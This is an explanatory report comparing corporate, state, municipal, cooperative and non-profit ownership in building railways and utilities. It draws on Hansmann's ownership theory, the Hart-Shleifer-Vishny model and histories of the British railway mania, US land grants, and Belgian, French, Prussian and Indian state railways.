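# Corporations, state enterprises and non-profits as developers of powerful technologies: railways, electricity, telecommunications and nuclear power compared

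## What forms of organisation are being compared, and why might ownership matter?

Between about 1830 and 1990, industrial countries built railways, electricity supplies, telephone systems and nuclear power stations under different forms of ownership. Shareholders paid for Britain's first main railway lines, while the Belgian state planned and built Belgium's. Most Americans made their telephone calls through a private company and most Europeans through the post office. Town councils ran power stations, farmers built their own electric lines, and governments owned the first nuclear reactors. Economic historians have used this variety to study whether ownership affected the service people received and the price they paid. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same question, because a few companies, some with unusual charters, develop the most advanced systems.

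### Five forms and three questions

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defines owning a firm as holding two rights, the right to control it and the right to its net earnings (*Ownership and Organizational Form*, 2006). This definition works for corporations, state enterprises and non-profits. For industries that need years of investment before they earn any money, it also helps to ask where the capital comes from.

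| Form | Who appoints the managers? | Who keeps the surplus? | Where does the capital come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Directors whom the shareholders elect | The shareholders | Shares, bonds, past profits |
| State enterprise | The national government, directly or through a board | The treasury, unless it lets the enterprise keep the money | Taxes and government borrowing |
| Municipal enterprise | The town or city council | The town, as lower taxes or lower prices | Local taxes and municipal bonds |
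| Cooperative | A board that the members elect, usually with one vote each | The members, as refunds or lower prices | Members' payments and loans |
| Non-profit | A board, which often picks its own successors | Nobody; the money must go back into the work | Gifts, grants, loans, past surpluses |

Some of these forms are more alike than they look. Hansmann calls the ordinary corporation a kind of "capital cooperative", because its votes and profits go to the people who supply one input, money. He treats a municipality as a consumer cooperative with a territory. Residents who have bought houses cannot easily switch to another supplier of streets and water, so they own the supplier together. A non-profit, by contrast, has controllers but no owners. The usual argument for it is that people trust an organisation more when nobody can keep the surplus for themselves.

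A state enterprise can be a government department, with its spending inside the national budget, or a separate company whose shares the state holds. A department competes with schools and the army for money each year. A state company can often borrow in its own name, though lenders usually assume that the government would repay its debts if the company could not.

Shares and bonds are the two ways a corporation raises money from outsiders. A bond is a loan with fixed interest and a repayment date. A share carries a vote and a claim on whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Suppose a company raises $60 million in bonds at 5 per cent and $40 million in shares. It owes the bondholders $3 million a year in interest. If it earns $7 million before interest, the shareholders get $4 million, a return of 10 per cent. If it earns $3 million, they get nothing, and if it earns less, its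 creditors may take control. Hansmann argues that if a company borrowed all its capital, its owners would have put in nothing and would be tempted to gamble with the lenders' money or pay it out to themselves. Giving votes to some of the people who supply the capital removes much of that temptation.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the company's creditors have no claim on their personal assets. Hansmann stresses a less well-known protection that works in the other direction, which he calls entity shielding. It gives the company's creditors first claim on the company's assets, ahead of its owners' personal creditors, so a bankrupt shareholder's bank cannot seize a railway's track. Together the two rules let thousands of strangers hold and trade shares in one railway without anyone checking their private finances. Neither protection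 was always available in full. The partnership, which does not fully protect its members from the firm's debts, was the dominant form of European business from the Middle Ages until the late nineteenth century.

### One supplier, and money that cannot be moved

Suppose a town of 10,000 households wants electricity. Repaying the money spent on laying cables under its streets costs $1 million a year, and each connected household adds $50 a year for power and meter reading. One company serving everyone spends $1.5 million a year, or $150 a household. If two companies each lay cables under every street and win half the customers, they spend $2.5 million between them, or $250 a household. Electricity supply in the town is therefore a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than two or more could. Competition would raise the cost of serving each household by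 $100, but a supplier without a rival has no obvious reason to charge only $150.

The cables are also a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot recover what it spent on them if it abandons the project or if someone seizes it. Unlike its vans, its trenches cannot be sold. If a second company arrived and a price war followed, each would keep serving customers at any price above $50, and neither would recover what it spent on cables. A rival that expects this may stay out even when the first company charges $200.

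The company is just as vulnerable in its dealings with the town. If the council promised a price of $150 and then ordered a cut to $60 once the cables were in the ground, the company would still do better to serve the town than to leave. Investors who foresee the order will want a guarantee before they build, or won't build at all. Common ownership is one way to protect both the customers from the company and the company from the council.

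Hansmann turns this into a general rule. Every group that deals with a firm (lenders, workers, customers) faces some cost when it contracts with a firm that others own, and would also bear some cost if it owned the firm, such as watching the managers and settling quarrels among its own members. The efficient owner is the group whose ownership makes the total of these costs across all groups smallest. His example of locked-in customers is the banks that issued VISA cards. Bank of America originally owned the brand and licensed it to other banks, which grew wary of investing in a system that a competitor could use against them. Bank of America eventually sold VISA to the banks that used it.

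### Residual control and the mixed forms

No contract covers everything. A railway contract may fix the fares and the number of daily trains but leave open how soon the company must replace a worn rail. The right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open is called residual control. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) treats public and private ownership as differing in who holds this right. The paper separates ownership from competition, though people often confuse the two. State firms can compete with one another, and a private firm can have a monopoly.

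The idea of residual control helps classify arrangements that are neither plainly public nor plainly private. Under a concession, the state lets a company build or run a service for a fixed period on set terms. The state may own the land and the track throughout, but the company makes the decisions that the terms leave open, so Hart and colleagues count it as the owner for that period. A regulated utility is a private monopoly. A public commission sets its prices and duties, typically by allowing a fair return on the money invested. Hart and colleagues also treat regulation as an incomplete contract, in which the commission fixes some things and the company decides the rest.

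In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state owns the factory or laboratory and a company or university runs it. The capital is public, and the staff work for the contractor, which usually earns a fee. A dissatisfied government can replace the contractor and keep the plant. A public benefit corporation is a shareholder company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose stated in its charter. Shareholders still elect the directors and may still receive the profits, so the answers to the three questions in the table are the same as for any other corporation.

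### A model of cost-cutting and quality

Hart and colleagues examine what difference ownership makes when a government can't write down everything it wants from a service. If it could, it could put the same terms into a company's contract or an employee's job description, and ownership would hardly matter.

Their model, whose main case is a prison, has one manager running one facility for one buyer, the government. The two sides agree on a basic service and a price, and the manager then looks for ways to change the service. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality, which harms the public by b(e). Effort i on quality produces improvements worth β(i), net of the cost of making them. Both sides can see all this, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot agree on rewards in advance. They bargain afterwards and split equally any gain that depends on their agreeing.

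Counting each unit of effort as costing 1, the gain to society is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

It is largest when the benefit from the last unit of each effort equals its cost: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime marks the rate of change as effort increases.

A private owner can cut costs without permission. The owner keeps the whole saving while the public bears the harm, so the owner cuts costs too far, to the point where c′(e) = 1. The owner also does too little to improve quality, stopping where ½β′(i) = 1, because the government pays extra for a better service only after bargaining, which leaves the owner with half the value.

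A public employee needs the government's approval for any change, so the two bargain over the saving minus the harm to quality, and the employee does take quality into account. But the employee gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government can adopt the idea and hire somebody cheaper to carry it out. In Hart and colleagues' model, λ is the share of an idea's value that would be lost without the person who had it. The employee stops at (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

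Leaving quality improvements aside for now, take an invented example in which the employee is irreplaceable (λ = 1). Effort e saves c(e) = 4√e and causes harm b(e) = θ·4√e, so θ is the harm done per dollar saved. The private owner maximises 4√e − e and chooses e = 4 whatever the value of θ, saving 8 at an effort cost of 4. The public manager maximises ½(1−θ)·4√e − e and chooses e = (1−θ)².

| | Private effort | Public effort | Surplus, private | Surplus, public | Best possible |
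|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| θ = 0.75 | 4 | 0.06 | −2.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

In both rows the private owner gains 4. In the first, the public loses 2 in quality, leaving a net gain of 2. In the second, the public loses 6, so the owner's search for savings causes a net loss of 2. The public manager never causes such a loss, but never produces much benefit either. The two forms perform equally well at θ = ⅓.

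That tipping point is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If the employee is half replaceable (λ = ½), the public employee makes less effort, and private ownership does better until θ reaches about 0.43. Adding quality improvements back in, with β(i) = 4√i, raises the tipping point to about 0.63, because the private owner has a stronger incentive to make them. On these numbers, the state does better in an inventive industry only if cost-cutting destroys more than about 63 cents of quality for each dollar saved.

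The general result is that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues conclude that cities should contract out rubbish collection, where there is little quality to lose. They also favour private weapons makers, because a government can write a weapon's performance into the contract and because invention matters so much. They would keep the armed forces public because a government may need to act quickly. It can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but if it had sold its nuclear weapons to a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and "this might be too late".

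### What the model leaves out

In the basic version, the official bargaining for the government wants only what is good for the public. When Hart and colleagues briefly relax this assumption, a politician who needs the votes of public employees privatises too little, while a corrupt one privatises too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a facility than a warden will pay for a job with no security.

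A second objection concerns why public managers have weak incentives. In the model, this is partly because the government can replace them. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes weak incentives to a lack of control rights, which it traces to softer budgets. A manager has less reason to avoid losses that the treasury will cover. Megginson and Netter's (2001) survey of privatisation research, *From State to Market*, offers some evidence that budgets matter. It includes a study of Polish firms that improved markedly while still state-owned, in the three years after the reforms of January 1990, when the government freed prices, let in competition and promised no more bailouts.

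Aldashev and Zanarone describe a case where state ownership is safer than private ownership because political institutions are too weak to restrain the ruler. A private firm often depends on promises to its suppliers that no court will enforce. If the ruler may seize the firm's future profits, the firm has less to gain from keeping those promises, and its suppliers know this. The ruler already owns a state firm's output, and so has more reason to keep the firm's promises.

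Hart and colleagues' model leaves out monopoly pricing because the government is the only customer. A railway or telephone company can also profit by charging more and serving fewer people, whatever effort it makes to cut costs or improve quality. Hart and colleagues show that private owners would put the right amount of effort into both if customers could judge quality and choose among perfectly competitive suppliers. That result is an especially poor guide to natural monopolies, which lack such competition.

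The model also assumes that the manager can always pay for the facility. This is acceptable for a prison but much less so for a national railway, where raising the money may be the main difficulty. It further assumes that a private owner runs the facility in person. In a large corporation, as the paper acknowledges in a note, a salaried manager shares the gains from an invention with shareholders and the customer, and so may have little more reason to invent than a civil servant.

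### Six tests

The histories that follow apply six tests, some taken from the model and others covering what it leaves out. *Raising capital* covers whether an organisation could find the money, and who lost it when things went wrong. *Cost and speed* covers what a mile of line or a power station cost and how long it took to build. *Breadth of access* covers who got the service and at what price, with particular attention to poor and rural customers. *Invention* corresponds to effort i. *Safety and accountability* corresponds to the harm b(e), and also covers whether anyone was held accountable for it. *Keeping to a stated purpose* covers whether an organisation with a declared public aim still pursued it decades later, after its funding or leadership had changed.

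The tests can conflict. A company that builds quickly by serving only rich districts does well on speed but badly on access, and this report has no formula for weighing miles of track against lives saved.

### Why comparisons mislead

Comparing the performance of public and private enterprises can mislead us about the effect of ownership, because owners were not assigned at random. Suppose a country has ten possible railway lines, five that would earn 8 per cent and five that would earn 2 per cent, whoever ran them. Companies build the first five, and the state builds the rest to connect the remote provinces. Private railways then earn four times as much as state ones on average, although ownership made no difference to any line. Megginson and Netter regard this non-random assignment as one of the two most serious difficulties in the field, along with finding suitable private firms to compare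 with state ones in countries that have few private firms.

If, as Hansmann argues, ownership tends to go to whichever group can bear it at the lowest cost, then a cooperative's success among farmers is weak evidence of how one would do in a city.

Railway ownership was far from randomly assigned. Bogart (2009), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, compared countries between 1860 and 1912 and found more nationalisation where the executive faced few constraints, the legal system followed French or German civil law, and neighbouring countries had strong armies. A government that fears invasion may want track to the frontier, which will probably lose money under any owner. Bogart (2019), in *Developmental States?*, compared two explanations for why states build railways. One is that the state owns more railways in poor countries because the benefits to society there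 exceed the profits by a wider margin, and the other is that it owns more where the law protects private investors poorly. Under either explanation, countries with state railways already differed from the rest in ways that affect railway performance.

During the Second World War the United States government seized "enemy" property and so became part-owner of 17 firms that it had not picked for their performance. A study in Megginson and Netter's survey found that these firms did about as well as private ones, whereas broad comparisons of large companies in the same survey mostly found that private firms did much better. This suggests that some of the usual gap reflects which firms governments end up owning, but 17 part-owned firms in a country full of private competitors are weak evidence of how much.

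The best test of the 1997 model is a study of ambulances in Stockholm, where dispatchers generally send the nearest suitable vehicle regardless of whether a private firm or the county runs it. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compared patients who called from the same small block, about 190 by 140 metres, so that chance largely decided which kind of crew arrived. The county monitored response times and could fine firms for slow departures, and private ambulances reached patients 7 per cent faster. But the contract did not cover survival, and patients who got a private ambulance were 0.42 percentage points more likely to die within three years, against a baseline of 31 per cent. This comes to roughly 420 extra deaths a year.

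The firms received a fixed sum, so they gained nothing from making extra trips or refusing them. Knutsson and Tyrefors point instead to staffing. Private crews worked longer hours, with more temporary staff and less training on the job, and left 32 per cent more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors conservatively estimate that the lost years of life were worth a quarter of the service's budget, considerably more than outsourcing had saved. These findings are very close to what the model predicts. However, patients could not choose their provider, and Knutsson and Tyrefors cite another Swedish study in which private nursing homes, which residents can choose, had lower mortality than public ones.

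Even a well-controlled comparison can hide differences among private owners. *When Does Privatization Work?*, a study of Central European firms after communism that corrects for several kinds of selection, found that privatisation improved performance when outsiders took control but not when insiders did. The gain was in revenue, with no comparable fall in costs, which fits poorly with the theory that private owners are especially good at cutting costs.

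Historians of railways and power stations rarely have a comparison as clean as the one from the Stockholm dispatch desk. They can follow one network through a change of owner, or compare similar plants under different owners, but ownership is usually not the only difference. When a government takes over a railway in wartime, for example, the traffic, wages and maintenance change too.

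## How did private companies finance and build the railways, and at what cost?

Private investors paid for almost all of Britain's railway network. Everywhere else, including the United States, governments put large sums into construction (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Britain is therefore the best place to see whether shareholders can finance a vast, immovable network, while the United States shows what companies did with public help.

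### Acts, deposits and calls

A British railway company needed a private Act of Parliament, a law that applied to its project alone. The Act made the company a legal body and let it force landowners to sell. This power was contentious because it allowed a profit-seeking business to turn people out of their homes, and because landowners dominated Parliament. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024), MPs felt they could justify the power only if the public was sure of getting a working railway in return.

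*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how promoters raised capital and sought an Act of Parliament. They advertised a prospectus in the newspapers, and people applied for shares. In the 1840s successful applicants paid a deposit of 10 per cent and received scrip, a certificate that entitled its holder to shares if Parliament passed the company's Bill. In November the promoters deposited their application, including a contract in which named subscribers agreed to supply three-quarters of the capital. A committee of MPs with no declared interest in the line then heard the case. Rivals used the hearings to attack each other. The vice-chairman of one railway accused the London and York of padding its list with invented subscribers. An inquiry found four false entries among 1,101, but the accusation still prevented the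 company from obtaining its Act.

The original subscribers were liable without limit for the company's debts until the Act passed, and afterwards owed only what remained unpaid on their shares. Limited liability was a privilege, because ordinary companies could not get it simply by registering until 1855.

Shareholders paid in instalments. In the 1830s the buyer of a £50 share might put down £2, and once Parliament had passed the railway's Act, the company would "call" for another £3 or £5 every few months (Odlyzko 2010, *This time is different*). This suited the builders, who needed the money gradually. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that it also magnified gains and losses. If investors think a fully paid £50 share will be worth £50, a share on which £5 has been paid is worth £5. If they raise their estimate by 10 per cent, to £55, the part-paid share doubles in value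 to £10. If they lower it to £40, the part-paid share is worth less than nothing, because the holder still owes £45 in calls. Some holders in the late 1830s paid other people to take their shares.

### The boom that paid

MPs rejected a Bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, in 1825 but passed another in 1826, and the line opened in 1830. Its success encouraged others to build railways, and in the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 new ones with about £36.4 million of capital. One of them, the 112-mile London and Birmingham, was financed entirely by private investors. It took five years to build and cost about £5 million, or 1 per cent of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP).

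For several years these looked like poor investments. In June 1835 a shareholder in what became the London and South Western Railway had paid in £10 for a holding worth £5.50. Costs overran, and the company issued more shares to cover them. By the end of 1843 an investor who had started with one £50 share and taken up every new offer had paid £95.50 for a holding worth £172. A year later that holding was paying over 9 per cent, while government bonds paid 3 per cent.

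That line did better than most. Across six prominent railways, construction cost twice the 1836 estimate, and profits in 1843 were 4.5 per cent of the investment instead of the promised 10.3 per cent. But this was still more than government bonds yielded, and dividends were rising, so by 1845 investors had some reason to think the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong.

### The mania of the 1840s

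Parliament received 63 railway applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845. The table uses Odlyzko's figures for the United Kingdom.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as share of GDP | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
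| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 1,918 |

Share prices peaked in August 1845, two years before construction spending did, and by April 1850 they had fallen by two-thirds on Campbell and Turner's index. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in a Yorkshire line, which had risen from £50 to £120 each but were worth £20 when she wrote about them in 1849. Ordinary shares paid an average dividend of 1.83 per cent in 1850. Companies kept building through the slump because they had spent so much on half-finished lines, and a small return on a complete railway was better than nothing. The network in service grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,600 in 1850.

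Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the disaster from published figures. They expected to have £200 million to £400 million invested in railways by about 1850, earning 10 per cent, or £20 million to £40 million a year. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, which was optimistic, the companies would need revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year, compared with £6 million in 1845.

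In the 1830s, companies employed "traffic takers" to count travellers on the roads, and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches had. The resulting revenue forecasts turned out roughly right, so Odlyzko uses the same method to estimate how much revenue was plausible. The government taxed coaches by their licensed capacity, so good records existed, and a well-known book by the statistician George Porter put coach travel in 1834 at 358 million passenger-miles. Twice that, at the usual fare of twopence a mile, comes to just under £6 million. Freight, in the same proportion to passenger revenue as in 1845, adds about £3 million. But the traffic takers' forecasts for all the lines authorised up to 1846 added up to at least £24 million. Odlyzko suspects they had counted the same traffic for more than one line.

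The railways actually took £14.4 million in 1851, far more than the £9 million this method allows, because the economy had grown and freight had grown faster than anyone expected. The calculation forecast revenue poorly, but the warning drawn from it was sound. By 1850 the companies had spent about £246 million, so a 10 per cent return required £24.6 million of profit. Their entire revenue that year, before the cost of wages or coal, was £12.7 million.

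Campbell and Turner's analysis of the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 casts doubt on the view, held by satirists at the time and many later writers, that the investors were simply naive. Women and clergymen, the stock examples of gullible investors, had put up 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants had put up 30.7 per cent. Nearly half came from 3,248 people who appeared in both lists and had backed an average of between five and six companies each. Railway directors and promoters chose investments no better than other experienced investors did, which counts against the theory that insiders cheated the public.

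The 1846 list leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and a merchant who subscribed in 1845 could have sold his shares to a schoolmaster before the crash. But Campbell and Turner's evidence is compatible with Odlyzko's. He thinks that almost everyone, including engineers and railway managers, shared the same mistaken beliefs about demand. If so, business experience would have been little protection. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) finds that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not beyond it. Private owners had a strong incentive to forecast accurately because they were risking their own money, but their forecasts were still far off.

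### Seven thousand miles too many?

Beyond shareholders' losses, the cost included track that Britain did not need. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network to serve the Britain of 1914, when the real one had about 20,000 miles. He estimated demand with a gravity model, in which traffic between two towns rises with their populations and falls with distance. By his account, 13,000 miles could have provided an equivalent service. Construction would have cost about 25 per cent less. *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) puts that saving at around 15 per cent of a year's GDP.

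Casson blames Parliament for sidelining the Railway Department, a small government office that assessed proposed lines in 1844 and 1845. A review in the Railway Gazette presents Casson's hypothetical network as the most efficient that anyone could have built with the knowledge of the time. Odlyzko accepts the layout for the sake of argument but disputes that planners at the time knew enough to design it. Planners in the 1840s did not use gravity models, hardly any of them expected traffic to keep growing, and they thought most passengers would travel between big cities. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds line forecast an average journey of 31 miles, but the actual average in 1843 was 14.

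This error made fashionable "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between cities and bypassed the towns along the way. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, was an enthusiast, and the Railway Department recommended a direct line. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw said that government planners would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines" and left many towns without a service, and he may well have been right. Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer of the day, at first put the waste at 14 to 18 per cent of the network's cost and later at about 25 per cent, so Casson's estimate of the waste is believable. It is much less clear that public planning in 1845 would have avoided that waste.

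Britain also paid more for each mile. In 1859 the reformer Edwin Chadwick published average costs per mile of £39,275 in England, £25,668 in France and £16,391 in Belgium (reproduced in Bailey 2003, *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*). Expensive land explains some of the gap. British companies also built to last from the start, while Americans built cheaply and expected to rebuild once the traffic came.

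### Why the state never used its option to buy

Many MPs had assumed that competition would keep fares down. In 1836 James Morrison, a wealthy draper and MP, told the House of Commons that railways were in effect natural monopolies, because the first company would take the best route and could cut its fares until a challenger gave up. He wanted Parliament to keep the right to revise charges periodically.

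Eight years later William Gladstone, the minister for trade and a future prime minister, put a version of this into law. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, the Treasury gained two powers over any new line 21 years after its authorisation. If profits had averaged 10 per cent or more over three years, it could cut fares, but then had to guarantee shareholders 10 per cent. Alternatively, it could buy the line, however profitable, for 25 times its average annual profit. A railway averaging £40,000 a year in profit would cost £1 million.

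The state's option to buy railways had defects from the start. It did not apply to lines that Parliament had authorised before 1844, which included several of the main trunk routes, so the state would have bought an incomplete network. Peel, for one, thought it wrong to change the terms for companies that had already invested "on the faith of Parliament". The Act also required Parliament to pass another law providing the money before the Treasury could give notice of a purchase.

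When the first purchases became possible in the mid-1860s, the railways had absorbed about £455 million, or half a year's GDP, and were earning around 4 per cent. That return was too low to trigger the cut in fares, and it complicated the purchase price because a company earning under 10 per cent could ask an arbitrator to add something for its prospects. Lord Derby asked the House of Lords what 25 years' purchase would come to for a railway that had earned nothing, according to Hansard's *Royal Commission on Railways*. In 1867, a royal commission on the question reported that the exempt lines were an obstacle and that the companies' accounts were too incomplete and inconsistent to show what they had earned.

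Political will for state purchase was also lacking. In an 1888 debate in Hansard's *Government control of railways*, a supporter recalled that the Commons had thought the terms exorbitant in 1865. An opponent quoted Gladstone, who by 1873 believed that only something close to "a rigid necessity" could justify the state going into business.

A less ambitious part of the Act had more effect. It required new companies, and older ones that returned to Parliament for more powers, to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday. The train had to average 12 miles an hour and stop at any station where passengers wanted it to. Third-class passengers got a seat and shelter from the weather for no more than a penny a mile.

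### Building across America with public money

The United States government wanted a railway to the Pacific before there were enough settlers to pay for one. Under the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864, it gave the companies building the line public land, eventually 20 square miles for each mile of track, in alternate squares along the route. It also lent them government bonds worth between $16,000 and $48,000 a mile, depending on the terrain, which they could sell. The 1864 Act let the companies borrow as much again from private lenders, whose claims would come before the government's if a railway failed.

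The directors of the Union Pacific, which was building west from Nebraska, found that construction offered quicker profits than running trains. Thomas Durant, its vice-president, and his associates took over a small finance company and renamed it Crédit Mobilier of America. The railway then awarded a contract at $50,000 a mile to a man with no means of carrying it out, who passed it to Durant's group. The chief engineer, Peter Dey, had thought $30,000 a mile was enough, and he resigned. Since the same men controlled both companies, overcharging moved money from the railway, where bondholders and the government had claims on it, to a company that they and their friends owned.

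The Union Pacific also had to get round a rule requiring it to sell its shares for cash at full face value, which few outsiders would pay. It paid Crédit Mobilier by cheque, and Crédit Mobilier used the money to buy the railway's shares at face value. Crédit Mobilier then resold them for whatever they would fetch, and the inflated construction contract covered the difference. To keep Congress friendly, Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading shareholder, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members for far less than they were worth and let some of them pay out of the dividends. A New York newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872, and the House of Representatives censured Ames the following year.

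The historian Richard White describes this kind of self-dealing as normal practice in *Railroaded* (2011). The Central Pacific, which built east from California, had a captive construction company. In the 1870s its legal expenses, which included spending on political influence, were more than three times its taxes. White argues that companies built too many transcontinental lines and built them too early. Parallel railways crossed thinly populated Kansas and North Dakota, and badly managed companies could not pay the interest on their debts. In 1893 the Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe all went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a bankrupt company while its creditors negotiate.

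By then Congress had responded to complaints from farmers and merchants that railways overcharged customers who had no alternative. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates. It banned secret discounts and agreements among railways to divide traffic, and generally forbade charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal body to regulate an industry in this way. But the commission needed the courts to enforce its orders, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress granted it that power in 1906.

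Bogart reviewed White's book for the Independent Institute and found its evidence of corruption stronger than its economic argument. He points out that a land grant transfers wealth from the public to a company but does not destroy it. Average freight rates in 1890 were 42 per cent of their 1870 level, although some of the fall may reflect a shift towards cheaper kinds of traffic. To prove that investors had misallocated their capital, White would have to show that it could have earned more elsewhere.

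Economists have also tried to measure what the railways were worth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated that moving the farm produce of 1890 by water and wagon instead of rail would have added costs equal to less than 3 per cent of national income. In a 2016 paper with the same main title, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured how farmland gained value as railways gave farmers access to distant markets. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60 per cent, an annual loss of about 3.2 per cent of national income.

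Both estimates cover the whole network, so neither can show whether a second line across Kansas was worth building. Fogel's earlier book on the Union Pacific is more relevant to White's question. It estimates that in the 1870s the railway's annual return on the cost of construction was nearly 30 per cent for society and about 12 per cent for the company. If that is right, the first transcontinental line was worth building despite the fraud, and White's argument applies better to the later lines.

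### Was it a useful bubble?

People who think that bubbles benefit society often cite the British manias, arguing that investors lost their money but the country kept the railways. Historians of bubbles doubted this argument when Harford (2025) interviewed them for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, a column prompted by talk of an AI bubble. William Quinn said that financing railways through a bubble had left Britain with a very inefficient network, with effects that persist today. Odlyzko said that investors who persevered had profited from the 1830s mania, but not from those of the 1840s and 1860s.

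The 1860s are the hardest case for the theory. Investors had learned to distrust ordinary railway shares, so contractors and financiers raised money through complicated securities and opaque accounts. They added about 5,000 miles of line, and the boom ended in financial crashes in 1866 and 1867. Odlyzko thinks it debatable whether the public gained more than investors lost.

The losses from the mania are hard to measure, partly because a shareholder's loss is not the same as society's. When Brontë's shares fell, some of the money she lost had gone to people who sold near the peak. George Hudson, the promoter whose companies included the one she had invested in, paid dividends out of new investors' capital and made companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. This theft moved money to other people, whereas the labour and iron used in a redundant line were lost for good. Casson's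 7,000 surplus miles are therefore a better measure of the waste than the fall in share prices, and should be weighed against the useful lines that investors financed during the mania.

Private finance limited who bore the losses. Quinn notes that a bubble does less damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. Those losses fell mainly on shareholders, many of them well-off. But when the Union Pacific failed in 1893, one of its largest creditors was the United States government.

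## What happened where the state built or took over the railways?

Britain's Treasury never used its 1844 option to buy railways, but many other governments bought lines or built their own. By Bogart's count, companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's railway mileage before 1860 and about 40 per cent in 1912. Governments bought over 50,000 miles of private lines, roughly a tenth of everything built, so they had built most of what they owned themselves. Bogart's *Developmental States?* found that states built a larger share of new lines in poorer countries, and that national income explained more of the pattern than the security of private property did.

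### Belgium, France and Prussia

Belgium, then the most industrialised country on the Continent, broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and in 1834 its parliament voted to build a national network at public expense. Trunk lines met at Mechelen, north of Brussels, and ran to the coast, to Antwerp and towards the French and German borders. Ministers wanted a trade route to the Rhine that avoided Dutch waterways, and they did not want Dutch financiers to control it. The state designed the lines and ran the trains, and taxpayers bore the risk. Once the trunk lines were finished, the government let companies build most of the rest, but it later bought 19 private lines between 1871 and 1908.

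In France, a law of 1842 divided the work between the state and private companies. The government acquired the land and built the roadbed and bridges, while companies laid the track, supplied the trains and ran them under concessions. At the end of a concession the line would revert to the state. A drawback of this arrangement is that a company with ten years left on its concession gains little from investing in a bridge that will last eighty. In the 1850s the government merged the companies into six regional monopolies with 99-year terms, and from 1859 it guaranteed the interest on money they raised for less promising lines. The treasury therefore carried much of the risk on these lines, while shareholders carried it on the main lines. The state took over lines before their concessions ended, buying struggling lines in the west in 1878 and the Western Company in 1909. In 1938 it merged the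 whole system into a national company, the SNCF, of which it owned 51 per cent.

Private companies had built much of Prussia's railway network. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck first wanted the new German Empire to own every railway in Germany, but the other German states resisted, so Prussia bought the lines on its own territory. Its state railways acquired 8,400 miles between 1879 and 1885. Shareholders exchanged their shares for government bonds, a government department ran the trains, and taxpayers took on the risk. By most estimates that Bogart cites, the railways supplied nearly 20 per cent of Prussian government revenue and earned 2 to 3 percentage points more than the government paid on its bonds. A profitable state monopoly can still neglect its customers. The critic Arthur Böhtlingk complained that the minister in charge kept admitting that the lines were full but never added enough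 capacity.

### India's guaranteed dividend

British companies built India's main lines in the 1850s and 1860s on terms that Dan Bogart and Latika Chaudhary (2015) describe in *Off the Rails*. The colonial Government of India gave the companies free land and guaranteed their shareholders a return of 5 per cent a year. If a railway earned less, the government paid the difference, recorded it as a debt, and took half of any later earnings above 5 per cent until the company had cleared the debt. The companies ran the trains, but the government chose the routes and the gauge and had a director on each board.

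Indian taxpayers bore most of the risk. By 1869 they had paid almost £30 million to British shareholders, and that year's payments equalled a fifth of the government's spending on public works. *Riding the Track of time Indian Railways* (2024), from the Indian think tank CSEP, puts the yield on British government debt at about 3 per cent over most of this period, so investors received a generous premium for very little risk.

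The guarantee also removed most of the reward for cutting costs. For example, if a company with £10 million of share capital earned £300,000, the government would add £200,000 so that shareholders received £500,000. If the managers saved £100,000, the government would add only £100,000 and shareholders would still receive £500,000. The company would owe the government less, but in 1869 the government forgave the arrears of three large companies in return for a permanent half-share of their profits above 5 per cent. One railway spent £52,000 on iron sleepers, the bars that support the rails, when treated timber would probably have lasted as long for about half the price.

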